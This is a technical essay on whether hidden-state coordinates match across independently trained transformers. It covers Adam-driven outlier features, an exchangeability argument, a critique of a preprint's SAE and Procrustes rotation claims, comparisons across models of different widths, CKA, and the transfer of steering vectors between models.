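Two models can start out computing the same function with different hidden-state axes. SGD takes the same step in either set of axes, but Adam doesn't, because on the first step it moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. The two models' functions will therefore diverge if Adam trains them.

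Later in training, the division matters most for gradients that are small but steady. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, then m and √v are both about 0.001, and the weight moves by the full η at every step, as it would if the gradient stayed at 1. Small, steady gradients that favour one coordinate can therefore have a large effect quickly. Outliers could plausibly grow this way, but this doesn't fully explain why they become as large as they do.

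### Training with other optimisers

If Adam is responsible, a model trained with SGD should have no outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Attention to Activation*, using GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also designed *OrthoAdam*, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back before applying it. The weights stay in their native axes. With the rotation from the table above, OrthoAdam would subtract (0.06, 0.08). Each set of weights gets its own rotation, so the layers share no preferred axes.

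Most of these models used a modified softmax. Softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, that weight has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. The modified version lets the weights add up to less than 1.

| Optimiser | Gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | modified | 230.4 | 26.6 |
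| Adam | one shared | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |

RMSProp, which like Adam divides each weight's update by a running scale, also produced outliers. SGD learns slowly, so the researchers trained the SGD models for eight times as long. SGD with momentum then reached a lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than Adam did, so incomplete training can't explain its low kurtosis.

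OrthoAdam is the cleaner test because it trains models about as fast as Adam. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, switching to OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together barely changed perplexity but reduced the kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on the others.

The last two rows of the table show that outliers can arise even when Adam's averages are not kept in the native axes. They came back when OrthoAdam was combined with either the ordinary softmax or separate gains. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2 but left it at 446.4 on the first token. In a Llama-style model, it made almost no difference unless the softmax was changed too.

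*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence with optimisers that people use for speed. Adam is a *diagonal* optimiser, meaning it scales each weight's update separately. SOAP, which is non-diagonal, rotates the gradients into axes fitted to them, runs Adam there and rotates the step back. Replacing AdamW (a common version of Adam) with SOAP in a 125-million-parameter model reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and also improved perplexity. These kurtosis figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the paper first averages each coordinate's size over many tokens. On its scale, a model whose coordinates are all the same size scores 1.

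Weakening Adam's division by raising ε helped less. A larger ε makes up more of the denominator, which evens out the step sizes. In the same model, a thousandfold increase in ε lowered the kurtosis only to 43.6.

Normalisation also plays a part. He et al. removed the normalisation layers from a 7-billion-parameter model and stabilised its training in other ways. The kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard model, even though both used AdamW. They concluded that extreme outliers come from combining normalisation layers with diagonal optimisers such as AdamW. Gains are not essential, since the version without them had the highest kurtosis in their comparison of normalisation layers.

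### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a weight matrix as a whole. The gradient matrix (strictly, a running average of it) can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If a rotation Q of the axes changes the gradient to QG, the step becomes QUVᵀ, so the step rotates with the axes. According to Gong and colleagues, both SOAP and an idealised form of Muon amount to running a version of Adam in rotated axes.

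Developers now use Muon to train large models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, which was trained with a version of it, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). But they usually still train the embeddings with Adam. Embeddings enter the residual stream directly, in the native axes, so Adam can still favour those axes.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and reported excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3:

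| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam throughout | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the model | 0.04 |

The usual combination of Muon and Adam barely reduced the outliers, and large ones remained even with Muon throughout. The full method also uses a single gain in each normalisation layer and adds a learned matrix next to the embedding and the unembedding, which spreads large values over many coordinates. A model trained this way on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

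*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models optimised with Adam and with Muon and found only small differences in kurtosis. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other, so a model trained with Muon may still have outlier coordinates.

### Outlier coordinates in current models

Recent models still have outlier coordinates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found them in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They distinguish massive activations, which appear on a few tokens such as the first, from *residual sinks*, which are coordinates with large values on nearly every token. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 on the first token, and 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Changes to attention in Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS largely remove massive activations,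 but the residual sinks remain.

The team, most of whom work on Qwen, argue that these coordinates control the scale of the others. For example, RMSNorm leaves the hidden state (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged when every gain is 1. If the first coordinate rises to 10, the RMS becomes 5.07 and the other three shrink to about 0.2. The first becomes 1.97, but a gain of 0.004 would reduce it to about 0.008. One of the team's models has a gain that small at its outlier coordinate, while most of its other gains are close to 1.

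Their experiments support this account. Training failed when they limited every value in a 2-billion-parameter model to 100 or less. When they instead gave a similar model a separate learned way to rescale its hidden states, its largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and its loss improved slightly. They leave open why training needs this kind of rescaling.

A volume control doesn't have to lie along an axis, because the RMS is the same in any rotated basis. But when each coordinate has its own gain, a single axis is convenient, because one small gain can remove the large value after normalization. If the value were spread over every coordinate, no set of gains could remove it without also suppressing everything else. This may be why separate gains brought the outliers back under OrthoAdam, although neither team tested that explanation.

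Some outliers have a different function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined the last layer of many language models and found outlier coordinates that raise the probability of frequent tokens. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of outlier coordinates needs to give both the layer and the index.

### Do the same indices recur?

The table below lists outlier coordinates reported for six models. The first three rows come from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and the others from Qiu and colleagues.

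| Model | Width | Outlier coordinates | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 1415, 2533 | massive activations |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 5,120 | 2100, 4743 | massive activations |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4,096 | 2070, 3398 | massive activations |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,096 | 1423, 1806 | massive activations (1423 is also a residual sink) |
| Qwen3-Next | 2,048 | 1572 | residual sink |
| Qwen team's 24.6-billion-parameter test model | 2,048 | 304 | residual sink |

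No index appears twice. Some papers may count from zero and others from one, but that couldn't hide a match, because the closest two indices from different models, 1415 and 1423, are eight apart. The fairest comparison is between the three models of width 4,096, which have six outlier coordinates between them, all different. Six indices out of 4,096 would rarely coincide by chance, so the lack of a match shows only that outliers have no strong tendency to appear at the same place.

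One variant of the Qwen team's test model had an extra learned multiplier for each coordinate before normalisation. In this variant, the large values appeared in the multipliers instead of the hidden state. The paper reports a multiplier of 7.19 at coordinate 1326, whereas the original model's outlier was at coordinate 304. This shows that the same role can move to another index in closely related models, although the two models differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

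### Why a special axis can have an arbitrary index

Adam treats all native axes alike, though it treats them differently from rotated ones. Swapping the entries of the gradient (3, 4) swaps the entries of every later quantity in Adam's calculation. Flipping the sign of an entry changes the sign of m but not v, so the step changes sign too. A signed permutation, which reorders coordinates and flips some of their signs, therefore changes Adam's steps in the same way as the gradient. Signed permutations are also the changes that leave a model with RMSNorm and separate gains computing the same function.

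Suppose coordinate 17 would become an outlier when a model with RMSNorm is trained with Adam. If someone swaps all the weights and gains of coordinates 17 and 203 before training, then uses the same data in the same order, every training step will be the same apart from rounding, but with the two coordinates swapped. The outlier will then grow at 203. Its position depends on the starting weights, which developers normally draw at random from the same distribution for every coordinate.

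## Does coordinate 17 correspond to coordinate 17 in another model of the same width?

If two models of the same width come from independent training runs, coordinate 17 in one is no more likely to correspond to coordinate 17 in the other than to coordinate 203. The swap that moved an outlier from 17 to 203 works for any coordinate, outlier or not.

### The exchangeability argument

Let θ be a model's starting weights and T(θ) its weights after training. Let P be a relabelling of the residual coordinates, for example one that swaps 17 and 203 throughout the model. Relabelling before training then gives the same result as relabelling afterwards:

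T(Pθ) = P · T(θ)

As in the outlier example, every training step is the same apart from the labels, provided that the optimiser treats all indices alike.

If the starting weights follow the same distribution for every coordinate, Pθ is exactly as likely as θ, so training is equally likely to produce the relabelled model and the original. The coordinates of a trained model are therefore *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

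Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove this for the hidden units of multilayer perceptrons trained with SGD, and say the result extends to convolutional networks and to Adam. They don't discuss residual streams, but their proof requires only a relabelling that leaves the loss unchanged, such as relabelling the residual coordinates the same way in every layer.

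Now train models A and B independently, and choose any measure of agreement between two coordinates, such as the size of their correlation on the same text. Swapping 17 and 203 in B gives an equally likely B, so

expected agreement (A's 17, B's 17) = expected agreement (A's 17, B's 203)

Suppose coordinate 17 of model A has exactly one true counterpart in model B. For models of width d, the chance that this counterpart is also number 17 is 1/d, or 1 in 512 at width 512. If every coordinate had a counterpart, an average of one coordinate in the whole model would share its counterpart's index by chance, at any width.

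Flipping the sign of every coordinate in B also gives an equally likely model, because starting weights are usually symmetric around zero. The expected correlation between coordinate 17 in A and coordinate 17 in B is therefore zero, even if the two are strongly correlated in some pairs of runs.

These are averages over possible training runs, so coordinates in a particular pair of models can still match by chance. The argument also doesn't establish how well coordinates match when a search can pair them regardless of index.

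### What the argument assumes

| Premise | Usual practice | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate's starting weights follow the same distribution | independent random draws | setting some coordinates by hand |
| The architecture treats all indices alike | true of the matrices and normalisation layers | fixed position codes added to set coordinates |
| The optimiser treats all indices alike | true of SGD and Adam | some learned optimisers |
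| The two runs are independent | different random seeds | copied weights, or the same starting weights |

Fixed position codes are the clearest exception in the architecture. The original transformer added a sine or cosine wave to each coordinate of the embedding, and the wave's frequency depended on the coordinate's index. Coordinate 17 received the same wave in every model of that width and design, so its index carried some information before training began. Many newer models, including Pythia, instead rotate the queries and keys inside the attention layers, which doesn't single out any residual coordinate.

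The premise about optimisers holds for Adam, which favours the native axes but treats them all alike. Laurent and colleagues think it probably fails for VeLO, an optimiser that is itself a trained neural network.

*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that relabellings and sign flips are also the only rotations that don't affect training with Adam. The first training step shows why, ignoring the tiny constant ε. If the gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves that one weight by the learning rate η. If a rotation spreads the gradient over k coordinates, Adam moves each of them by η, so the step has length η√k. The length stays η only if k = 1, so a rotation that makes no difference must send each axis to an axis, possibly with its sign reversed.

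According to *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023), if two transformers differ only by a rotation, any rotation, and SGD trains them on the same data in the same order, they will give the same outputs at every step, provided the model has no separate gain for each coordinate. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the corresponding conditions on the starting weights of fully connected networks. Rotations require independent normal draws, while relabellings require only independent draws from one distribution.

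With SGD and normally distributed starting weights, theory alone would predict that independent runs differ by a uniformly random rotation. With Adam, it predicts only that the numbering and signs of the coordinates are random. Experiments are needed to determine whether the axes themselves are also random in Adam-trained models.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann claims that they are. The paper is a May 2026 preprint by an independent researcher working alone. It compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a language model with 71 million parameters, six blocks and a width of 512. The copies come from the collection described in *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs so that five Pythia sizes have ten seeds each.

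McCann also trained small transformers with 104,448 parameters and a width of 64. They read sequences of three kinds of brackets and report each bracket's type, how deeply it is nested and whether the sequence is still valid. Five of these models shared frozen embeddings and output weights taken from the first of the five. Another five had nothing deliberately in common.

The main test uses an SAE, whose two halves both depend on the model's axes. The encoder reads the hidden state and computes how active each feature is. The decoder has one column of d numbers per feature, and it adds up the columns of the active features to rebuild the hidden state. McCann trained an SAE on one seed and applied it to the others, measuring success by *explained variance*:

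EV = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the hidden states)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average hidden state scores 0. A reconstruction that has the right average and spread but is unrelated to the input scores −1, because its error is twice the variance.

McCann then repeated the test after a Procrustes fit. Let X and Y contain the hidden states of two models on the same tokens, with one row per token and the averages removed. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) gives the standard formula for the rotation R that best maps X onto Y:

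XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations, and Σ holds a strength for each pair of matching directions.

| Models | EV without rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, shared embeddings and outputs | negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Small models, independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

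The SAE's failure without rotation is strong evidence that coordinates do not match by index in these models. If they did, the SAE should have worked on the other seeds without correction. It did work directly after the small models' common embeddings, the one site where those models were certain to share coordinates.

The recovery is harder to interpret. In the small models, McCann also tested the SAE on random noise with the same average and covariance as the real hidden states, and the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98. It therefore reconstructs almost any input with that average and covariance, so a rotation that aligned only the directions of largest variance could score nearly as well as one that matched every feature.

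A stricter measure is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models from 0.009–0.075 to 0.252–0.437, depending on the site. Even with rotation, most of the variation in a typical feature's activity remains unexplained.

The small models also differ in ways that a rotation of the stream doesn't remove. McCann searched for relabellings and rotations that would align their weights, but the best result missed his threshold for a match by a factor of about 280. The effects of removing individual components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds.

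### The decoder-cosine problem

Researchers sometimes compare SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and matched each feature's decoder column to the closest column in the other seed's SAE. About 98% of features in the small models, and at least 99% at the middle layers of Pythia-70m, had a match with similarity above 0.5. The average best match in Pythia-70m was 0.91 to 0.93. The seeds look nearly identical by this measure, but an SAE trained on one seed fails on the other.

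McCann concludes that the decoders match while the encoders use rotated axes, but this conflicts with the claim of a random rotation. A decoder reconstructs hidden states in its own model's axes, so if one model's hidden states are a rotated copy of another's, its decoder columns should be rotated too. At width 512, a direction and its randomly rotated copy have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.04. Even the best match among 4,096 unrelated columns (eight per coordinate, as in McCann's smaller SAEs) would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

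Similarities above 0.9 therefore need another explanation. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, with many decoder columns barely moving during training. Training each SAE from a different random seed would test this.

Results from other SAEs add to the doubt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained on two different models are unlikely to agree far more than SAEs trained on one model. The type of SAE matters, though. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, cites earlier work in which SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type McCann used, were quite stable across seeds.

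McCann also overstates how much earlier work depends on decoder cosines. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair features by how strongly their activity correlates on the same tokens. Each model learns its own basis, so they then compare the arrangement of the paired features using measures that rotation doesn't affect. One of their comparisons is between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, whose decoder columns have 512 and 768 entries, so a cosine between them would be undefined.

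### Steering vectors

McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, a preference between names and the size of numbers from one Pythia-70m seed. When he added them unchanged to the other seeds, they changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model, measured by KL divergence. He calls this "inverted" transfer.

KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions move, but not in which direction, so a larger value could mean a reversed effect, an unrelated one or general damage to the model. If the two models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, we would expect an unrelated effect, because the original vector would be nearly perpendicular to the correct one for the new model. The result shows that copying a steering vector by index is unsafe, but not that the vector's meaning flips.

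Results were less uniform for the small models with shared output weights. A vector for nesting depth, which those weights tie to fixed directions, transferred almost perfectly. A vector for invalid sequences needed about four times the usual strength, and a vector for closing brackets caused damage at a strength that had no effect in the model it came from.

The abstract says that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between models, but the reported tests used unrotated vectors. In his own post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists the benefit of rotating them as a prediction. (*Atlas-Alignment* did transfer steering vectors with a Procrustes fit, between other models.)

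### Is the fitted rotation uniformly random?

McCann's boldest claim is that R is a uniform draw from all possible rotations, known as the *Haar* distribution. His post asks readers to examine this claim most closely. Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which would be the correct map if the indices agreed. The distance is the square root of the summed squares of all entries of R − I. Since RᵀR = I, expanding the square gives

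‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) − 2 tr R + tr I = 2d − 2 tr R

The trace, tr R, is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which links a coordinate to the one with the same index in the other model. If every coordinate matches its same-index counterpart perfectly, the trace is d and the distance is 0. A trace of 0 gives a distance of √(2d), which is 32 at width 512.

| Models | Distance from I | Trace of R | Average diagonal entry |
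|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, shared embeddings and outputs | 9.4 to 10.7 | 19.8 to 6.8 | 0.31 to 0.11 |
| Small models, independent | 10.80 to 11.25 | 5.7 to 0.7 | 0.09 to 0.01 |
| Pythia-70m (average) | 31.99 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |

The Pythia-70m figure is an average over 56 fits, one for each of seven sites in eight pairs of seeds. Every pair includes seed 1. On average, a coordinate in one seed has almost no connection to the coordinate with the same index in another, as expected from the exchangeability argument.

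But the trace can't distinguish a random rotation from a random relabelling with random signs. In both cases, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one model were an exact copy of another with every coordinate moved up one place and the last moved to the front. Every diagonal entry would be 0 and the distance exactly 32, although each coordinate would have a perfect counterpart.

Some coordinates in the independent small models probably agree by index. McCann says the models' distances match the random prediction of 11.31 to within 5%, but the smallest distance, 10.80, implies a trace of 5.7, more than five standard deviations above zero. These models use a fixed six-number code for position, which could raise the trace by as much as 6 if it occupies the same six coordinates in every seed.

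To rule out a relabelling, McCann also measured the distance from R to the closest permutation matrix. The distance was 29.6 for Pythia-70m, and an exact relabelling would give 0. If half the signs were flipped, the distance would still be at most 22.6, so R is not a pure signed permutation either. Sweeney defines a related measure that is easier to interpret, the average absolute value of the entries of R at the positions where the closest signed permutation is nonzero. It is 1 for a signed permutation, and McCann's distance corresponds to about 0.14 for his closest permutation.

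McCann attributes even this small overlap to the search, since the best of many permutations will always fit a random matrix a little. That is mostly right, but the numbers don't quite match. In a random rotation of width 512, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, so even choosing the largest entry in every row would leave a distance of about 29.8. A search that also accepted negative entries and let several rows choose the same column would give 29.6, so the discrepancy may come from how he ran the search. Running the search on simulated random rotations would show whether it does.

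The measure is also barely affected by a few matching coordinates. Twenty perfectly matched pairs among 512 would reduce the distance by only about 0.6, so two models could share a small set of axes even if the rotation between them looks random overall.

The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on a circle, and those of a Haar rotation are spread almost evenly around it. McCann compared the eigenvalue angles from his fits with those from simulated Haar rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 for all the fits together and 0.0068 to 0.0104 for individual fits, with p-values of about 1 in every case.

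This test has almost no power to tell a rotation from a relabelling. Moving every coordinate up by one place gives 512 evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random relabelling consists of a few closed loops (17 to 203, 203 to 5, and so on back to 17), and each loop adds its own evenly spaced set. With 512 coordinates there are typically about seven loops, so the eigenvalues depart from an even spread by at most about 0.014. A single fit would need a departure of about 0.063 to fail the test at the usual 5% level. *On smooth mesoscopic linear statistics of the eigenvalues of random permutation matrices* (2019) describes the same similarity in theory, with the number of eigenvalues on a fixed arc varying about as little for random permutations as for random unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of rotations.

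The p-values are all close to 1, which suggests that the test's assumptions don't hold. If they did, the p-values would be scattered between 0 and 1. The test assumes independent data points, but the eigenvalues of a rotation tend to be spaced apart, which makes the gaps between the observed and expected distributions smaller than they would be for independent points. McCann tested each fit separately to address this, but the dependence remains because it is between eigenvalues of the same matrix.

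The solution R = UVᵀ leaves out Σ, so a direction that barely varies affects the distance as much as one that accounts for most of the hidden state's variance. Suppose XᵀY has 1,000 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that R is the identity. If noise changes 0.01 to −0.01, the second diagonal entry of R changes from 1 to −1 and the distance rises from 0 to 2, even though the first direction still matches perfectly.

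If XᵀY doesn't have full rank, several rotations fit equally well, as *LDLE* (2021) notes. McCann says that the hidden states before Pythia's first block have extremely low rank. For the other sites, *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) puts the error in R at no more than twice the size of the noise in XᵀY, divided by the smallest gap between the singular values of XᵀY. When two singular values are nearly equal, this limit is too large to guarantee that R is accurate.

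Noise could therefore make much of R look random, but it would probably not hide index agreement. If two models shared coordinates, every well-determined direction would add about 1 to the trace. Ten such directions would reduce the distance to 31.7, which is below the range of 31.94 to 32.03 that covers the middle 80% of McCann's values. The method can also detect shared axes, since two checkpoints from a single Pythia run gave a distance of 16.81.

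The noise does weaken the claim about uniform rotations. The few directions that carry most of the variance could be related in a more orderly way, for example if outlier coordinates only moved to new indices, while hundreds of weak directions made the whole matrix look random. Fitting R separately on two halves of the text would show which parts of R are stable.

McCann's language models are tiny by current standards, and he says he has not tested models with 10 billion parameters or more. Sweeney provides some evidence from models larger than McCann's, though his paper is also a single-author preprint. He compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and compared two separately trained versions of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The best signed permutation of all their coordinates predicted hidden states on new text worse than the average hidden state did. The search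 for that permutation could have matched every coordinate to the one with the same index.

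## What happens when the two models have different widths?

Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has a width of 1,536. Therefore 768 of Gemma's coordinates, or a third of them, have no coordinate with the same index in Qwen. Coordinate 1,800 is one example. Index agreement is undefined for these coordinates unless someone adds a rule that makes the two coordinate lists the same length.

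### Shortcuts for pairing coordinates by number

Four such rules come to mind:

| Shortcut | What it does to this pair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | drops Gemma's coordinates 1,537 to 2,304 | the first 1,536 coordinates agree by index |
| Zero-padding | adds 768 zeros to the end of Qwen's hidden state | the same, and that Qwen has nothing like Gemma's last 768 coordinates |
| Interpolating | treats Gemma's list as a curve and resamples it at 1,536 points | neighbouring coordinates have related values |
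| Relative position (i/d) | pairs Gemma's coordinate 1,800 with Qwen's coordinate 1,200 | coordinates run in a meaningful order from first to last |

Truncating the wider state and zero-padding the narrower one are almost the same operation. The dot product of a padded Qwen state with a full Gemma state equals the dot product of the original Qwen state with a truncated Gemma state, because the added zeros remove Gemma's last 768 coordinates from the sum. Both rules treat those coordinates as expendable, though nothing in Gemma makes them less important than the others. Swapping coordinates 17 and 1,800 throughout Gemma would leave its outputs unchanged, but truncation would then discard what used to be at coordinate 17.

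Interpolation is reasonable for images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. In a transformer, no computation links coordinate 17 more closely to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 2,000. For example, resampling the vector (3, 4, 0) at its two ends gives (3, 0). Swapping the last two coordinates throughout the model does not change the model's output, but the same resampling then gives (3, 4).

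The relative-position rule makes sense for layers, which is probably why it seems reasonable for coordinates. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares layer 14 of 32 in one model with layer 21 of 48 in another, since both are about 44% of the way through. Layers have an order because each one works on the output of earlier layers. Coordinates have no such order, since no computation requires coordinate 1,799 to come before coordinate 1,800.

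The exchangeability argument for models of equal width applies here too, since it only requires relabelling one of the two models. For independently trained models that meet its premises, any rule that chooses partners by index alone does no better on average than drawing them at random. (Truncation can be correct for pruned and nested models, whose makers build one model out of another's coordinates.)

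### One function, many wider versions

Even if a wide model contained an exact copy of a narrow one, the copy could be embedded in the wider hidden state in many different ways. Theus and colleagues show this with a rectangular version of a rotation matrix. Let N be the narrow width, M the wide width, and V an M × N matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then VᵀV is the identity matrix, so V preserves lengths and angles.

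Two such matrices can lift the hidden state h = (3, 4) into three coordinates:

V₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]], so V₁h = (3, 4, 0)

V₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 0.6], [0, 0.8]], so V₂h = (3, 2.4, 3.2)

V₁ pads the narrow model's hidden state with a zero. V₂ spreads the 4 over two coordinates, as 2.4 and 3.2, but the wider model can still recover it. The weight row (0, 1), which picks out the 4 in the narrow model, becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 4.

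RMSNorm complicates this because it averages the squared coordinates, and the wider model has more of them. The squares add up to 25 in all three versions, so the RMS is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54 in the narrow model and √(25/3) ≈ 2.89 in the wide ones. The narrow model's normalised state is (0.85, 1.13), but the wide ones are (1.04, 1.39, 0) and (1.04, 0.83, 1.11), which are too large by a factor of √(3/2), or about 1.22. In general the factor is √(M/N). Theus and colleagues cancel it by multiplying the next weight matrix by √(N/M), here about 0.82. For an exact match, the constant ε inside RMSNorm also has to shrink to two-thirds of its value. Going from Qwen2.5-1.5B's width of 1,536 to Gemma-2-2B's width of 2,304 would require the same correction, because the ratio is also 3/2.

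Otherwise, the rules for rotating a model carry over, with V in place of Q. At widths of 1,536 and 2,304, the number of independent ways to vary V is

MN − N(N + 1)/2 = 2,358,528

and every choice gives the same outputs.

Leaving the gains in the normalisation layers narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Suppose the narrow model's gains are 2 and 1. Apart from the factor of 0.82, the second wide model can use gains of 2, 1 and 1. These turn (3, 2.4, 3.2) into (6, 2.4, 3.2), which is exactly V₂ applied to the narrow model's (6, 4). When the widths are equal, distinct gains allow only signed permutations, so each coordinate has one match. In this example, the narrow model's coordinate 2 has two partial counterparts in the wide model, and neither is the single correct match.

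The results above concern exact copies. Theus and colleagues also tried to align separately trained image models with widths of 256 and 512. They expanded the smaller model to the larger width and mixed the two models' weights. The loss rose noticeably when the mixture was close to the smaller model. They found a path with no rise only by shifting the mixture towards the larger model, which is weaker evidence of alignment than a flat path all the way between the two.

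### Comparing inputs instead of coordinates

Two models of any width can read the same text, and a comparison can use the inputs as its common index. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) does this by asking whether the models agree about which inputs are alike. First subtract each coordinate's average over all the inputs. Let K_ij be the dot product of model A's hidden states for inputs i and j, and L_ij the same for model B. Then

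CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, K and L are both 1,000 × 1,000, whatever the widths of the models.

Here are three invented models, one with two coordinates and two with three:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (0.6, 1, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
| cats | (1, −1) | (−0.6, 1, −0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
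| runs | (−1, 1) | (0.6, −1, 0.8) | (0, 0, −1) |
| run | (−1, −1) | (−0.6, −1, −0.8) | (0, 0, −1) |

Model A's first coordinate separates nouns from verbs, and its second separates singular from plural. The dot product of "cat" is 2 with itself, −2 with "run", and 0 with each of the other two words. Model B has the same dot products, so its CKA with A is 1, even though B has the noun–verb distinction at coordinate 2 and splits the singular–plural distinction between coordinates 1 and 3. Model C has only the noun–verb distinction. For A and C, the numerator of CKA is 16 and the two sums in the denominator are 32 and 16, so their CKA is 16/√(32 × 16), or about 0.71.

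Rotating one model's hidden states leaves every dot product between that model's hidden states unchanged, so CKA doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that individual coordinates match. Dot products add up over coordinates, so a single outlier coordinate that varies by hundreds from one input to the next may also determine most of the score.

### Vocabulary tokens as anchors

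Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so each token has a vector in every model. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors for 20,000 tokens within each model, then correlated these values between models of different sizes. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, only the unembeddings matched those of the smaller models. Correlations were low within the Gemma 2 family, and the researchers didn't know enough about how Google trained those models to explain why.

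They also approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. Each weight corresponds to a neighbouring token rather than a coordinate, so the weights can also be compared between models of different widths. For most tokens, the weights were very similar in the models compared.

These similarities suggested a way to reuse steering vectors. Lee and colleagues' method, Emb2Emb, has three steps:

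1. Take the unembedding vectors of the same 100,000 tokens in a source model and a target model.
2. Use least squares to fit a matrix A that turns the source vectors into the target vectors as closely as possible.
3. Multiply a steering vector v from the source model by A, and add Av to the target model's hidden states.

According to the researchers, a map fitted at the very end of a model should also work in the middle because adding a token's unembedding vector to the final hidden state raises that token's score, and skip connections carry additions made in earlier layers towards the end.

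Researchers moved steering vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 (widths 2,048 and 3,072) to the 8B version (width 4,096). Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. In most cases, the probability of that answer changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. In GPT-2, transferred vectors usually reduced toxic text about as well as the receiving model's own vectors on 1,199 prompts. The tokens nearest to a transferred vector also made sense. For example, a vector for preferring immediate rewards, moved from the 8B model to the 3B one, was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

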